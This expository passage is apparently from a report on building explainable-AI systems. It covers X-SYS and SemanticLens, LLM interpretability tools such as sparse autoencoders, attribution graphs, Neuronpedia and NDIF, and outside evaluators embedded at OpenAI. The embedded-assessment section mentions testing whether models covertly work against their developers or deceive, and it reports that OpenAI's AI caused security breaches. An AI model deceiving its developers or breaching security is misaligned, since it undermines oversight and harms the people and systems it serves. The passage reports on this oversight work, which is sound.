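Responsiveness means answering within Nielsen's one-second limit. Traceability means being able to link an explanation to the model, data and settings behind it, and to the person who requested it. A system is adaptable if the team can add methods or replace models without interrupting everyone else's work. Scalability means handling more users and more kinds of users, since an auditor and a doctor need different explanations from the same system.

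These properties can conflict. Preparing every heat map in advance makes a system responsive but less adaptable, because the team has to prepare them all again for each new model. Caching saves time, but careless caching makes answers harder to trace. X-SYS has no numerical targets and no rule for which property should take priority, so each team has to decide. A hospital might require the system to return 95% of answers within a second when 50 people are using it, but accept waiting a day to reproduce an explanation from last year.

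### The five components

X-SYS divides the work among five components. The right-hand column shows how Labarta and colleagues match them to the parts of SemanticLens, their tool for searching and altering the internal workings of image models.

| Component | What it does | Part of SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|
| User-interface services | Display explanations, keep track of what the user is looking at and turn clicks into requests | Web application |
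| Explanation services | Run explanation methods, combine their results and make experimental changes to a model's behaviour | Search service and model-inspection service |
| Model services | Run the model, give access to its internal activity and report its version and training data | The same two services |
| Data services | Store inputs, background data, finished explanations and users' histories, with version numbers | A service that prepares explanations in advance, and a file server |
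| Orchestration and governance | Route requests, decide which to answer at once and which to queue, manage the cache, check permissions and keep the audit log | Agreed message formats |

Suppose a doctor opens a photograph and asks for a heat map. The interface sends a request to orchestration and governance, which checks that the doctor may see this patient and looks for a stored heat map. If there is none, it passes the request to an explanation service, which gets the photograph from the data services and has the model services run the model several times. The data services then save the heat map with the model version, and the doctor sees it.

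The interface sends a request in one agreed format and receives the answer in another, instead of calling LIME or any other method directly. Engineers can therefore replace the method without rewriting the interface. This works well if the new method returns the same kind of answer. The interface could show results from LIME and SHAP in the same way, but a counterfactual explanation would need a different display. The meaning of an answer can also change while its format stays the same. In the earlier loan example, both values for income, −2 and +2, would fit in the same field.

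Sending everything through one component makes it easier to enforce permissions, but if that component fails, nobody gets an explanation. A hospital would need at least one spare copy running.

The last row of the table is the weakest match. A message format can standardise requests, but it can't block unauthorised ones or keep a log. Labarta and colleagues list closer integration with access control and audit logging as future work. SemanticLens therefore provides little evidence about the component a bank would need to meet most of its legal duties.

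### From user actions to system capabilities

Labarta and colleagues give five examples of what users' actions require from a system:

| User action | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Change the level of detail | Consistent ways to group and split the data, an index for fast retrieval, and a record of where each view came from |
| Compare cases or models | Saved versions of models and data, identifiers that do not change, and views that stay in step |
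| Ask "what if?" | Fast recalculation or approximation, a cache, and checks on which changes are allowed |
| Switch between types of data, such as images and text | A consistent way to match items across types, with shared settings |
| Return to recent work | A log of actions, saved state, and a history that only the right people can open and replay |

**Comparing two models.** The engineer wants to see the June and August versions of the melanoma model side by side. The model services have to keep both versions available, and the data services have to supply both with the same photograph and settings. If the engineer picks another photograph on the left, the view on the right has to change to the same one, or the engineer will be comparing different patients.

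Comparing the models' internal components, such as individual neurons, is harder. Retraining can give component 858 a different job, so its number is not a reliable identifier. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, match components by meaning. They represent what each component responds to as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and look for the most similar vector in the other model. The overall similarity of model M to model N is

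S(M→N) = average, over all components of M, of the similarity to the closest component of N

If the old model has three components whose closest matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the result is 0.7, and the third component represents something the new model may have forgotten. Because the calculation starts from the old model's components, it may not reveal something new that the new model has learned, such as how to recognise rulers. To check for that, the engineer would also have to run the calculation from the new model to the old one.

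**Asking "what if?"** A loan officer changes an applicant's income from £30,000 to £35,000. The system should first check that the change makes sense, and reject a negative income or a falling age. It then needs to compute a new score and attribution. The score is almost instant, but KernelSHAP took 21 seconds to compute the attribution in the earlier example. The interface could show the score at once and add the attribution later, provided it removes the old attribution in the meantime. The table in X-SYS lists fast recalculation as a requirement, but a team still has to find a method that is fast enough.

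An engineer may want to return to last month's note that one component of a model responded to rulers. A bookmark that stores only the component's number will open the current model, where that number may refer to a different component. The system therefore has to save the model version, photograph, settings and selected component with the note. It also has to check permissions again when someone opens the bookmark, because the engineer may have moved to another team.

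### A search for "pasta"

SemanticLens lets people search an image model for components that respond to a particular idea. Someone worried that a model relies on watermarks, for example, can type "watermark" and look at the results.

The software first has to establish what each component responds to. Dreyer and colleagues run a collection of images through the model and pick the ones that activate the component most strongly. They crop each image to the part that mattered, leaving out anything whose attribution is below 1% of the highest value. They then give the crops to a foundation model such as CLIP, which converts both images and text into vectors and gives similar vectors to a photograph of spaghetti and the word "pasta". The average of the crops' vectors is the component's embedding:

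embedding = (1/n) × (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(xₙ))

where F is the foundation model and x₁ to xₙ are the crops. Averaging reduces the influence of whatever else happens to be in the pictures. In experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 30 crops per component were enough for the average to settle.

Labarta and colleagues demonstrate the search on ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network. When the user selects the network, the search service loads the foundation model, and the web application fetches a previously drawn map of the network's components. The map places components with similar embeddings close together, so those for food form one cluster and those for cars another.

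The user types "pasta", and the browser sends the search service a request with three fields: the list of search terms, an identifier for the network and the name of the foundation model. The service uses the foundation model to convert "pasta" into a vector and gets the components' embeddings from the file server. It compares the two by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between vectors and not on their length:

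similarity = (q · e) ÷ (|q| × |e|)

where q is the vector for the search term and e a component's embedding. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. Dreyer and colleagues also subtract each component's similarity to an empty phrase where they can, because otherwise some components would score well for almost any text.

The service returns the search term, the components with their scores, and the highest and lowest scores. The browser uses these to colour the map. In one search, the best match was component 858, labelled "carbonara", with a score of 1.00, and a nearby component for "dough" scored 0.74.

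Preparing the embeddings in advance saves a lot of work. ResNet50's last block has 2,048 components, so using 30 crops for each would require converting 61,440 crops, after running the whole image collection through ResNet50. With vectors of 512 numbers, a common size, a search in that block needs about a million multiplications, which take around a millisecond on an ordinary computer. The user probably spends longer waiting for the network connection. These are estimates, since Labarta and colleagues do not report search times.

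The software has probably rescaled the scores so that the best match gets 1.00, because a word and an average of photographs almost never have a cosine similarity of 1. For example, if the raw scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, a component with 0.25 would get (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.75. After rescaling, some component would score 1.00 even for a concept the network had never learned. Dreyer and colleagues label components automatically and leave a component unlabelled if no label is similar enough. A search could use the same kind of threshold and report no match.

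### What the messages leave out

The printed request has no explicit field for the model version, the user or the time. Engineers could put the version in the network's identifier, and the web server could log users and times separately, but the format requires neither. The response doesn't include the network's identifier, so someone reading only a saved response can't tell which model it describes.

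An audit would also need the version of the component embeddings. The team might rebuild them from a different image collection without changing the network, and the search could then rank the components differently.

Labarta and colleagues say the message format supports traceability by linking interactions to the state of the system. It does so only in part, because it identifies the network and the foundation model only by name. To fix most of this, the format could also record the user, the time, fingerprints of the network and the embeddings, and a reference number that connects each response to its request. Traceability matters more when the stakes are high. For example, a hospital might well need to know why its staff concluded that a cancer detector was safe.

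### Switching off a component

SemanticLens also lets users change how strongly a component responds and see whether the prediction changes. The rule is

a′ = a(1 + m)

where a is the component's original activation, a′ the new one, and m a number between −1 and 1 that the user sets with the interface. With an activation of 4, setting m to −0.5 reduces it to 2, setting it to 1 doubles it to 8, and setting it to −1 switches the component off.

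Labarta and colleagues applied this to WhyLesionCLIP, a model for skin lesions. Adding the word "regular" to a photograph of a melanoma led the model to misclassify it. To find the cause, they used Concept Relevance Propagation, which divides a prediction into contributions from the model's components. Component 30496 had the highest attribution for the text. Setting m = −1 for that component returned the prediction to melanoma.

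This test is better evidence than a heat map over the text, which would indicate which regions may have affected the model's output. The test changed one component and left the photograph alone, so the component clearly influenced the result. The engineer with the ruler could use the same test to find out whether the ruler caused the misclassification.

But correcting the diagnosis for one photograph doesn't show that the altered model is safe. The component may also respond to something useful, in which case switching it off would cause new mistakes. Before changing a model that doctors use, the engineer should test the alteration on many photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, with and without text, and count both missed melanomas and false alarms.

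The formula also cannot increase a component's activation from 0, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0. Users can therefore test whether the model was misled by something it detected, but not what would have happened if it had detected something it missed. Many missed melanomas could result from the model failing to detect a relevant feature.

Each alteration in effect creates a new version of the model. SemanticLens displays a list of the changes, and every saved result should include it. Otherwise, someone might later mistake the altered model's answer of "melanoma" for the original model's.

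### Evidence for X-SYS

SemanticLens is the only system that Labarta and colleagues have built with X-SYS. They based the architecture partly on their experience of developing SemanticLens and partly on selected earlier research, so it is unsurprising that the two fit together. A better test would be for a different group to use X-SYS for something other than images, such as credit decisions.

They report no response times, no tests with many simultaneous users and no study of whether people understood a model better after using the tool. They acknowledge most of this and suggest measuring speed, capacity, reproducibility and traceability with standard benchmarks. The pasta and melanoma examples show that the functions work, but not that they work quickly for many users at once or that the architecture made them easier to build.

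An experiment could address the last point by having two similar teams each build an explanation tool for the same loan model, one with X-SYS and one without. Both teams would then add a second explanation method, replace the model and reproduce 20 old explanations. Researchers would learn more about the architecture from the hours each team needed and the explanations it failed to reproduce than from another demonstration.

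### Earlier designs

The idea of separating an explanation system into parts is at least 20 years old. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) describes software meant to let trainees question the computer-controlled characters in military simulations after an exercise. Earlier explanation software was tied to one simulator, so the team built a version that others could reuse.

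In their design, a database stores the simulation's logs and the rules behind the characters' behaviour. The user picks a character, a moment and a question. A dialogue manager passes the question to a reasoner, which looks up the answer in the database, and a language generator puts it into English. The interface is separate and communicates with the rest through messages, much as in X-SYS.

Core and colleagues used the design with two simulators. In one, a student plays an army captain who has to persuade a doctor to move a clinic. The student can ask the doctor why the negotiation failed and get the answer "I no longer trusted the Captain". For this simulator, the team had to define 110 questions and the database query that would answer each one.

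The main difficulty was getting the reasons out of the simulators. A program that only tells soldiers to throw a grenade before they enter a room doesn't contain the reason for throwing it. Someone has to add the reason by hand and update it whenever the behaviour changes. For the doctor, Core and colleagues covered only the rules about trust, out of hundreds of rules. Modern models usually contain no such rules, so this part of the design is out of date. But every question referred to a particular moment in the log, and in that respect it was easier to trace than a request in SemanticLens. Core and colleagues had not yet evaluated how well the system helped students learn, but they planned to.

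*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent design from BMW for goodwill payments, which are contributions a carmaker makes to repairs that the warranty doesn't cover. Fixed rules could settle only half of about 689,000 past requests, and people had to assess the rest. A model recommends what share of the costs BMW should pay, from 0% to 100%, and the assessor decides.

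When a case needs an assessor, one service produces the recommendation and queues a request for an explanation. A second service takes requests in order, runs KernelSHAP and stores the results in a database. Assessors and auditors read them on a separate dashboard. Each explanation took about 25 seconds and up to 10 gigabytes of memory, and a case could need two, one for labour costs and one for parts.

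The delay hardly matters here, because assessors usually open a case some time after it arrives. A carmaker with 25,000 such cases a year would have about 70 a day, and one machine could explain them all in under an hour. But if they all arrived at once, the last would wait nearly an hour. The queue would also be little help to an assessor who wanted to change the car's mileage and see a new explanation, which would take 25 seconds even with no one else waiting.

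Haas and colleagues also describe a six-phase process for deciding what to build: identify the people who need explanations, choose the methods, design the interface, implement the system, test it technically and evaluate it with its users. X-SYS starts from what users want to do but offers no comparable procedure for finding that out. The procedure changed the outcome at BMW. The researchers had expected staff to prefer rule-based explanations because the company already used a rule-based system, but the 36 people surveyed slightly preferred feature attributions.

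In a second survey, of 23 people, about half preferred a short text listing the reasons for and against a payment to the three other formats, which included charts. Respondents generally agreed that the explanations increased their trust and would help them work faster, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone worked faster or made better decisions. They also tested the explanations' stability and found that small changes to a case, such as adding 100 to the mileage, altered the five most important features or their order about half the time. The top two rarely changed, so a text with only two reasons would be safer than one with five.

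Labarta and colleagues consider the design by Haas and colleagues too closely tied to one implementation to serve as a general guide. That criticism is fair, but Haas and colleagues report running times, memory use and users' opinions, and there are no such results for X-SYS.

Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues (2024), at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany, have a more ambitious aim. *Towards a Computational Architecture for Co-Constructive Explainable Systems* outlines a system in which the explainer and the recipient produce an explanation together, which they call co-construction. The architecture builds on MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge), a scheme for software that adjusts itself, in which the first four are steps that share the same knowledge.

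For instance, a loan applicant might ask what a guarantor is. A system of this kind could detect the question, infer that its explanation was too technical, plan a simpler one and present it. It would also record what the applicant now knows. X-SYS can store a user's history and preferences, but none of its five components is designed to estimate what the user has understood.

Such estimates would complicate the audit record. Two applicants could get different explanations of identical decisions because the system's estimates of the applicants differed. The bank would therefore have to save the estimates too, and these are personal data.

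The German group's design was at an early stage when it appeared. *Architecture(s) of Co-Constructive XAI Systems*, a web page from TRR 318, the research centre behind the design, lists implementation among the next steps. Three members of the group have since presented a conversational system for adaptive explanations in *Towards Co-Constructed Explanations* (Mindlin, Booshehri and Cimiano, 2025).

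### Explanation services from cloud providers

Many companies would rather rent an explanation system than build one, but renting has become harder. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. Amazon closed SageMaker Clarify to new customers in July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. They will get security improvements but no new features, according to AWS's *Model Explainability*.

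Microsoft has changed where it offers model explanations. In March 2026, it still documented them as part of its Responsible AI dashboard, which helps engineers debug models, but it had removed an older explanations page a year earlier. In *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (Smith, 2025), a customer asked where the charts had gone, and a Microsoft moderator directed them to the dashboard. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* describes an older package that could run an explainer alongside a live model. That package belonged to a development kit that Microsoft stopped supporting on 30 June 2026, according to *Azure ML*, a help page from the software company Board.

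Google recommends the open-source versions of SHAP and LIME as alternatives, and AWS notes that Clarify was built on SHAP. Customers can therefore keep the method, but they have to replace the scheduling, storage and monitoring that came with the service.

AWS also publishes reference architectures for explanation systems. They combine eight AWS products and include working code, which makes them much more concrete than X-SYS. They save explanations in the same version history as the training runs, which provides better traceability than the messages in SemanticLens. But they are designed for scheduled checks and for engineers working in notebooks, so a loan officer who wants to ask follow-up questions would still need an interface and a service fast enough to answer them.

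A bank that uses Google's service and may have to defend an old explanation should save the results, settings and background data before the March 2027 deadline. While the old service is still running, the bank should also recompute some explanations with its new software to check that the results match.

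## Interactive tools for large language models

A credit model may have 30 named inputs, such as income, but a large language model computes thousands of unnamed numbers at each layer for every word it processes. Before a tool can explain a model's answer, researchers have to find something inside the model that people can understand. The tools then face much the same demands as the bank's. Users want quick answers and the chance to ask follow-up questions, the models change, and their owners restrict who may look inside.

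### Features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to read because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a combination of more readable features. It computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

where x is the model's activity, z the list of feature activations and x̂ the reconstruction of x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets W, V, b and c. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual quantity to minimise:

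|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The list z is often 32 times as long as x, but most entries in z are zero for any given word.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. If a feature for Texas points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), a feature activation of 5 reproduces both numbers exactly, and the user sees "Texas: 5" instead of the two neuron activations. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or have another language model read them and write a label.

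An attribution graph shows how features lead to an output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes open software for drawing these graphs. The software uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. For each prompt, it holds fixed some rescaling steps and the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on the words before it. The total input to any feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and one backward pass through the network computes them all.

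Say the Texas feature receives a total input of 8, of which 6 comes from a feature for Dallas and 1 from a feature for "state". The remaining 1 comes from an error node, which represents activity the transcoders failed to reproduce. These numbers become the weights of the graph's arrows.

Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a Texas step between Dallas and Austin. To test that step, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The features can clearly control the answer, but activations this far from normal are weaker evidence of what the features do in ordinary use.

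A graph can also omit the explanation entirely, in two ways that faster servers would not fix. Because the software holds attention fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. And if much of the activity passes through error nodes, the graph may leave out the main mechanism.

### What one graph costs

The software by Hanna and colleagues works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models.

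Transcoders are often much bigger than the model they explain. One set for Gemma-2 2B has 2.5 million features, each of which can contribute to every later layer. With 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per layer, that comes to about 80 billion stored numbers, or 160 gigabytes, which is about 30 times the size of the model. To save memory, the software keeps most of the transcoders on disk and loads parts of them as needed, which takes time.

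Long prompts are also a problem because they take much more memory. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and the graph stores a number for every pair of features. If a ten-word prompt has 5,000 active features, the table of pairs takes up about 100 megabytes, and a 100-word prompt would need about 10 gigabytes. Users can limit the number of features that the software traces, but this may leave out one that matters.

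Each graph explains only the model's choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At five seconds per graph, explaining every token of a 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes, even if the later graphs took no longer than the first. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs of separate inputs into an account of how the model does a task. People still label and group the features largely by hand, which probably takes longer than computing the graphs.

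### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look up and search for features, change their strength and draw attribution graphs without writing code. Its founder, Johnny Lin, reported in June 2025 that a graph for Gemma-2 2B took "a few seconds" (Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). That is probably within Nielsen's ten-second limit, but too slow for a display that changes as the user types. By November 2025 the site could also draw graphs on request for a model with 4 billion parameters.

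Neuronpedia retrieves most of what it shows from storage. A model's features are the same whatever question a user asks, so the site can prepare their labels and example texts once and serve them to everyone. Lin (2025) reported in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site stored more than 4 terabytes of data in March 2025, covering 11 models, over 60 million features and over 3 billion activations, or roughly 50 activations and 67 kilobytes per feature. It now stores more than 5 terabytes and lists 40 models, counting variants separately. The largest with a stated size is Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. In August 2026 the site announced a faster engine for running models but gave no speeds on its home page.

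A user can search 50 million features by their labels, which needs only stored data. Finding the features that a user's own text activates is slower, because the site has to run that text through the model.

The number of users does not seem to be the main difficulty. Lin reported a record of 100,000 automated requests in one day, an average of just over one per second, although real traffic comes in bursts. To prevent overload, the site limits how much each user can request, but it raises the limit for free for researchers who ask. Users had drawn almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025.

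Feature labels complicate record-keeping because they can change. An older labelling method described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, while a newer one called it "cities". Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the feature predicts that the next token will be 8. Neuronpedia made the newer labels the default in its graphs for some layers of Gemma-2 2B. Someone who reopens a saved graph after such a change may read a different explanation, although the model, features and arrows are the same. A complete record would therefore include the labels and the method that produced them.

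The site otherwise keeps good records. Every graph has its own link, which also stores the features a user has selected and how they are grouped. The links identify the model only by name, but this is fairly safe for Gemma-2 2B because Google has published the weights and later models have different names.

Neuronpedia consists of separate services that exchange messages in a published format, so a team can keep the web pages and replace the server that runs the models. Labarta and colleagues recommend this kind of separation in X-SYS. Neuronpedia is better evidence than SemanticLens that the separation works when many people use a tool regularly. However, when Lin released the code, he warned that outsiders might find it too poorly documented or structured to use.

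### Sharing one very large model

Loading a model can take longer than running an experiment on it. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity on one sentence with its activity on another to see whether the output changes. On a machine with four high-end graphics processors, loading Llama 3.1 8B took 6 seconds, and patching 32 examples took a third of a second.

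NNsight is a programming library in which a researcher writes an experiment, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that runs it on a model already in memory. NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations to insert into the model's computation and sends the list to NDIF as a text file. NDIF returns only the results that the researcher asked to keep.

In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, loading time on the researchers' own machine grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF avoided this wait but added a roughly constant delay for sending the request. It was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The advantage is greatest for a single question, because a researcher who keeps a model loaded waits for it only once.

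For the largest models, memory is a bigger obstacle than time. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storing them alone requires eleven 80-gigabyte graphics processors. If 20 research groups each loaded a copy, they would need 220 processors. NDIF keeps one shared copy of each model and ran a pilot programme with Llama 3.1 405B. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed single experiments, so their results do not show how long people wait when many send requests at once.

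Sharing a model is safe only if one person's experiment cannot affect another's. With NDIF, users see a copy of the model's parameters, and any changes they make disappear when the experiment ends. They also need the model provider's permission to use each model. Garçon, an internal research system at Anthropic, lets researchers run any code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model.

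The text file that NNsight sends contains the whole experiment, so a researcher can save it and run it again. The file therefore also provides most of an audit record, but the researcher still has to record the model version, and NDIF has to keep that version available.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also found that in 60.6% of their sampled papers from February 2023 onwards, researchers studied models that scored under 40% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, although far better open models existed. They suggest that engineering is part of the reason, which fits Labarta and colleagues' diagnosis. But small models are also cheaper and easier to understand, so some researchers would choose them anyway.

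| | Circuit-tracing software | Neuronpedia | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 14 billion parameters | 70 billion for stored features; 4 billion for graphs on request (2025) | 405 billion (pilot) |
| Time per query | Depends on the user's machine | A few seconds per graph on Gemma-2 2B | No loading time, plus a roughly constant network delay |
| Memory or storage | 15 to 40 GB of graphics memory | More than 5 TB of stored data | About 810 GB for the largest model |
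| Sharing | Each user runs a copy | Public site, with limits per user | One copy of each model for all users |

### When the model changes

If the old autoencoder doesn't fit a new version of the model, its millions of stored labels and example texts may no longer apply either.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested autoencoders that Google had published for two Gemma models on pruned versions of those models. Pruning, a common way to shrink a model, sets some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda selects weights based on both their size and how active their inputs are. The table shows the share of variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, where 0% would be perfect.

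| Model | Change | Variation missed | Features active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 1.1% | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% of weights removed (Wanda) | 2.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% removed (magnitude) | 7.7% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 26.7% | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% removed (Wanda) | 28.3% | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% removed (magnitude) | 36.9% | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50% removed (magnitude) | 53.3% | 57.9 |

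After Wanda pruning, the old autoencoders worked almost as well as before. Magnitude pruning reduced their performance more, and on Gemma 3 it cut the number of active features by more than half. A user who noticed that a feature no longer activated could not tell whether the model had stopped using the concept or the autoencoder had stopped detecting it.

Some features may have changed meaning even if the error is low. An engineer could check by running the same texts through both versions and comparing which texts activate each feature most.

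Old features can also be useful in a model that has learned to process images. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) applied autoencoders trained on Gemma language models to image-and-text models built from Gemma. The features looked promising as inputs to a classifier. But unlike a person who relies on the labels, a classifier learns how much weight to give each feature, so it can make good use of one whose label has become wrong.

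Attribution graphs seem to carry over less well between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tried to rebuild the graph from one autoencoder using features from another trained with a different random seed. The average score was 0.246 when one feature replaced each original and 0.568 when up to 32 did. If a perfect match scores 1, even 32 substitutes recovered only part of the graph, and few users would want to read 32 labels in place of one.

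That result matters most when a developer trains a new model from scratch. The new model's internal directions have no set correspondence to the old ones, and the two models may have layers of different sizes. Researchers generally find the features again for each new model, and Neuronpedia, for example, has separate collections for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. For fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, the old features are a reasonable starting point if someone tests them first. The engineer may even want to see how the features change, and *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* describes autoencoders as particularly effective for tracking these changes between stages of training.

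### Closed models

All these tools need access to a model's internal activity, which commercial services do not normally provide. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can send prompts and read answers, but cannot see which features were active or switch one off. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list NDIF's lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation. They argue that companies could run a similar service themselves without revealing their models' parameters.

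In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced the release of its graph-drawing method for open models. Neuronpedia also displays graphs that Anthropic made for its own model Claude Haiku 3.5. Outsiders can explore these graphs but can't submit a new prompt to follow up on what they find.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

A few outsiders are now getting more access to AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

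*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of OpenAI's statement. The table combines the statement with the terms the assessors published.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring systems |
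| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | The internals of models, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Outputs from saved versions, and records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with their unedited written reasoning |

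Only Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, is explicitly tasked with analysing them. The others could in principle do so if they are allowed to load a saved version of the model into their own software, but the published terms do not guarantee this. A model's written reasoning also differs from its internal activity, because it may leave out what determined the answer.

The assessors cannot publish everything they find. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI may remove confidential information from Transluce's report, and that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model was deceptive, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI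 refused, and says its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the project's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

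Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

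These terms make outside checking difficult because nobody outside OpenAI could repeat an assessor's experiment on an unreleased model, even with a perfect record of it, including the exact version and settings. Readers would have to trust the assessor, much as CK had to trust Dun & Bradstreet until a court intervened.

### Use in developers' routine work

Developers want to understand their models' internals. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were investigating how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire's new assignment comes closest to routine use because its main audience is the OpenAI researchers who would act on its findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than independent assessment.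 That lack of independence would be a weakness in an audit but not in a debugging tool. OpenAI has announced the plan but has not yet reported any results.

According to Ai2, the research institute that develops the open Olmo models, Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 had released the training data and software as well as the model. However, this was a single project carried out by an outside company.

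Garçon shows that Anthropic's researchers had an internal system for inspecting large models by 2021, but it was a research tool. The papers and posts about Neuronpedia, the circuit-tracing software and NDIF also describe research. None describes a developer relying on these tools in routine work, such as deciding whether a model is safe to release.

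## Whether better systems would fix the failure

According to Labarta and colleagues, the main obstacle to using explanations in practice is "no longer absent methods" but the lack of a way to build complete systems around them. As an argument, this diagnosis has four premises:

1. Adequate explanation methods already exist.
2. People would make good use of explanations if they could question them.
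3. Delay, inconsistent answers, outdated explanations and missing records are what stop them.
4. Better architecture can remove these obstacles without new methods.

If all four premises are true, organisations with better explanation systems should get much more use out of their explanations. But the argument can be weak even if each premise is plausible. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were. In practice, each premise holds for some people and tasks but not others. Labarta and colleagues do not set out the argument in this form, and they accept that an explanation does not guarantee understanding.

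### A perfect system with a bad method

Suppose a bank's model refuses loans mainly because of applicants' postcodes, but its explanations always cite income and missed payments. The rest of the system works perfectly. Each explanation arrives in 50 milliseconds, the same question always gets the same answer, and the audit record contains everything needed to reproduce it. The bank still refuses applicants who increase their income, pay their bills on time and reapply. An auditor who replays an old explanation gets the stored result, so the check passes even though the explanation was false.

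A good system makes unfaithful explanations more harmful, because people are more likely to act on explanations that are quick and consistent. The explanation methods therefore have to be adequate too. But even a faithful explanation is little use if it takes an hour to produce and nobody knows which model it describes.

Defenders of the systems diagnosis can reply that an interactive system would help expose the bad method. If a loan officer raises the applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000 and the score barely moves, income was probably not the main reason for the refusal. A printed list of reasons does not allow that test. However, the officer has to think of the test and have time to run it, and many features are harder to test than income. With a heat map, the obvious test is to grey out the highlighted patch, but the altered photograph may be unlike anything in the model's training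 data, so the result is hard to interpret.

### Whether the methods are good enough

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should have settled what an explanation should achieve before developing methods. Of the 617 papers in their review, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any goal for explanations. Without an agreed goal, different tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a heat map can pass one and fail another.

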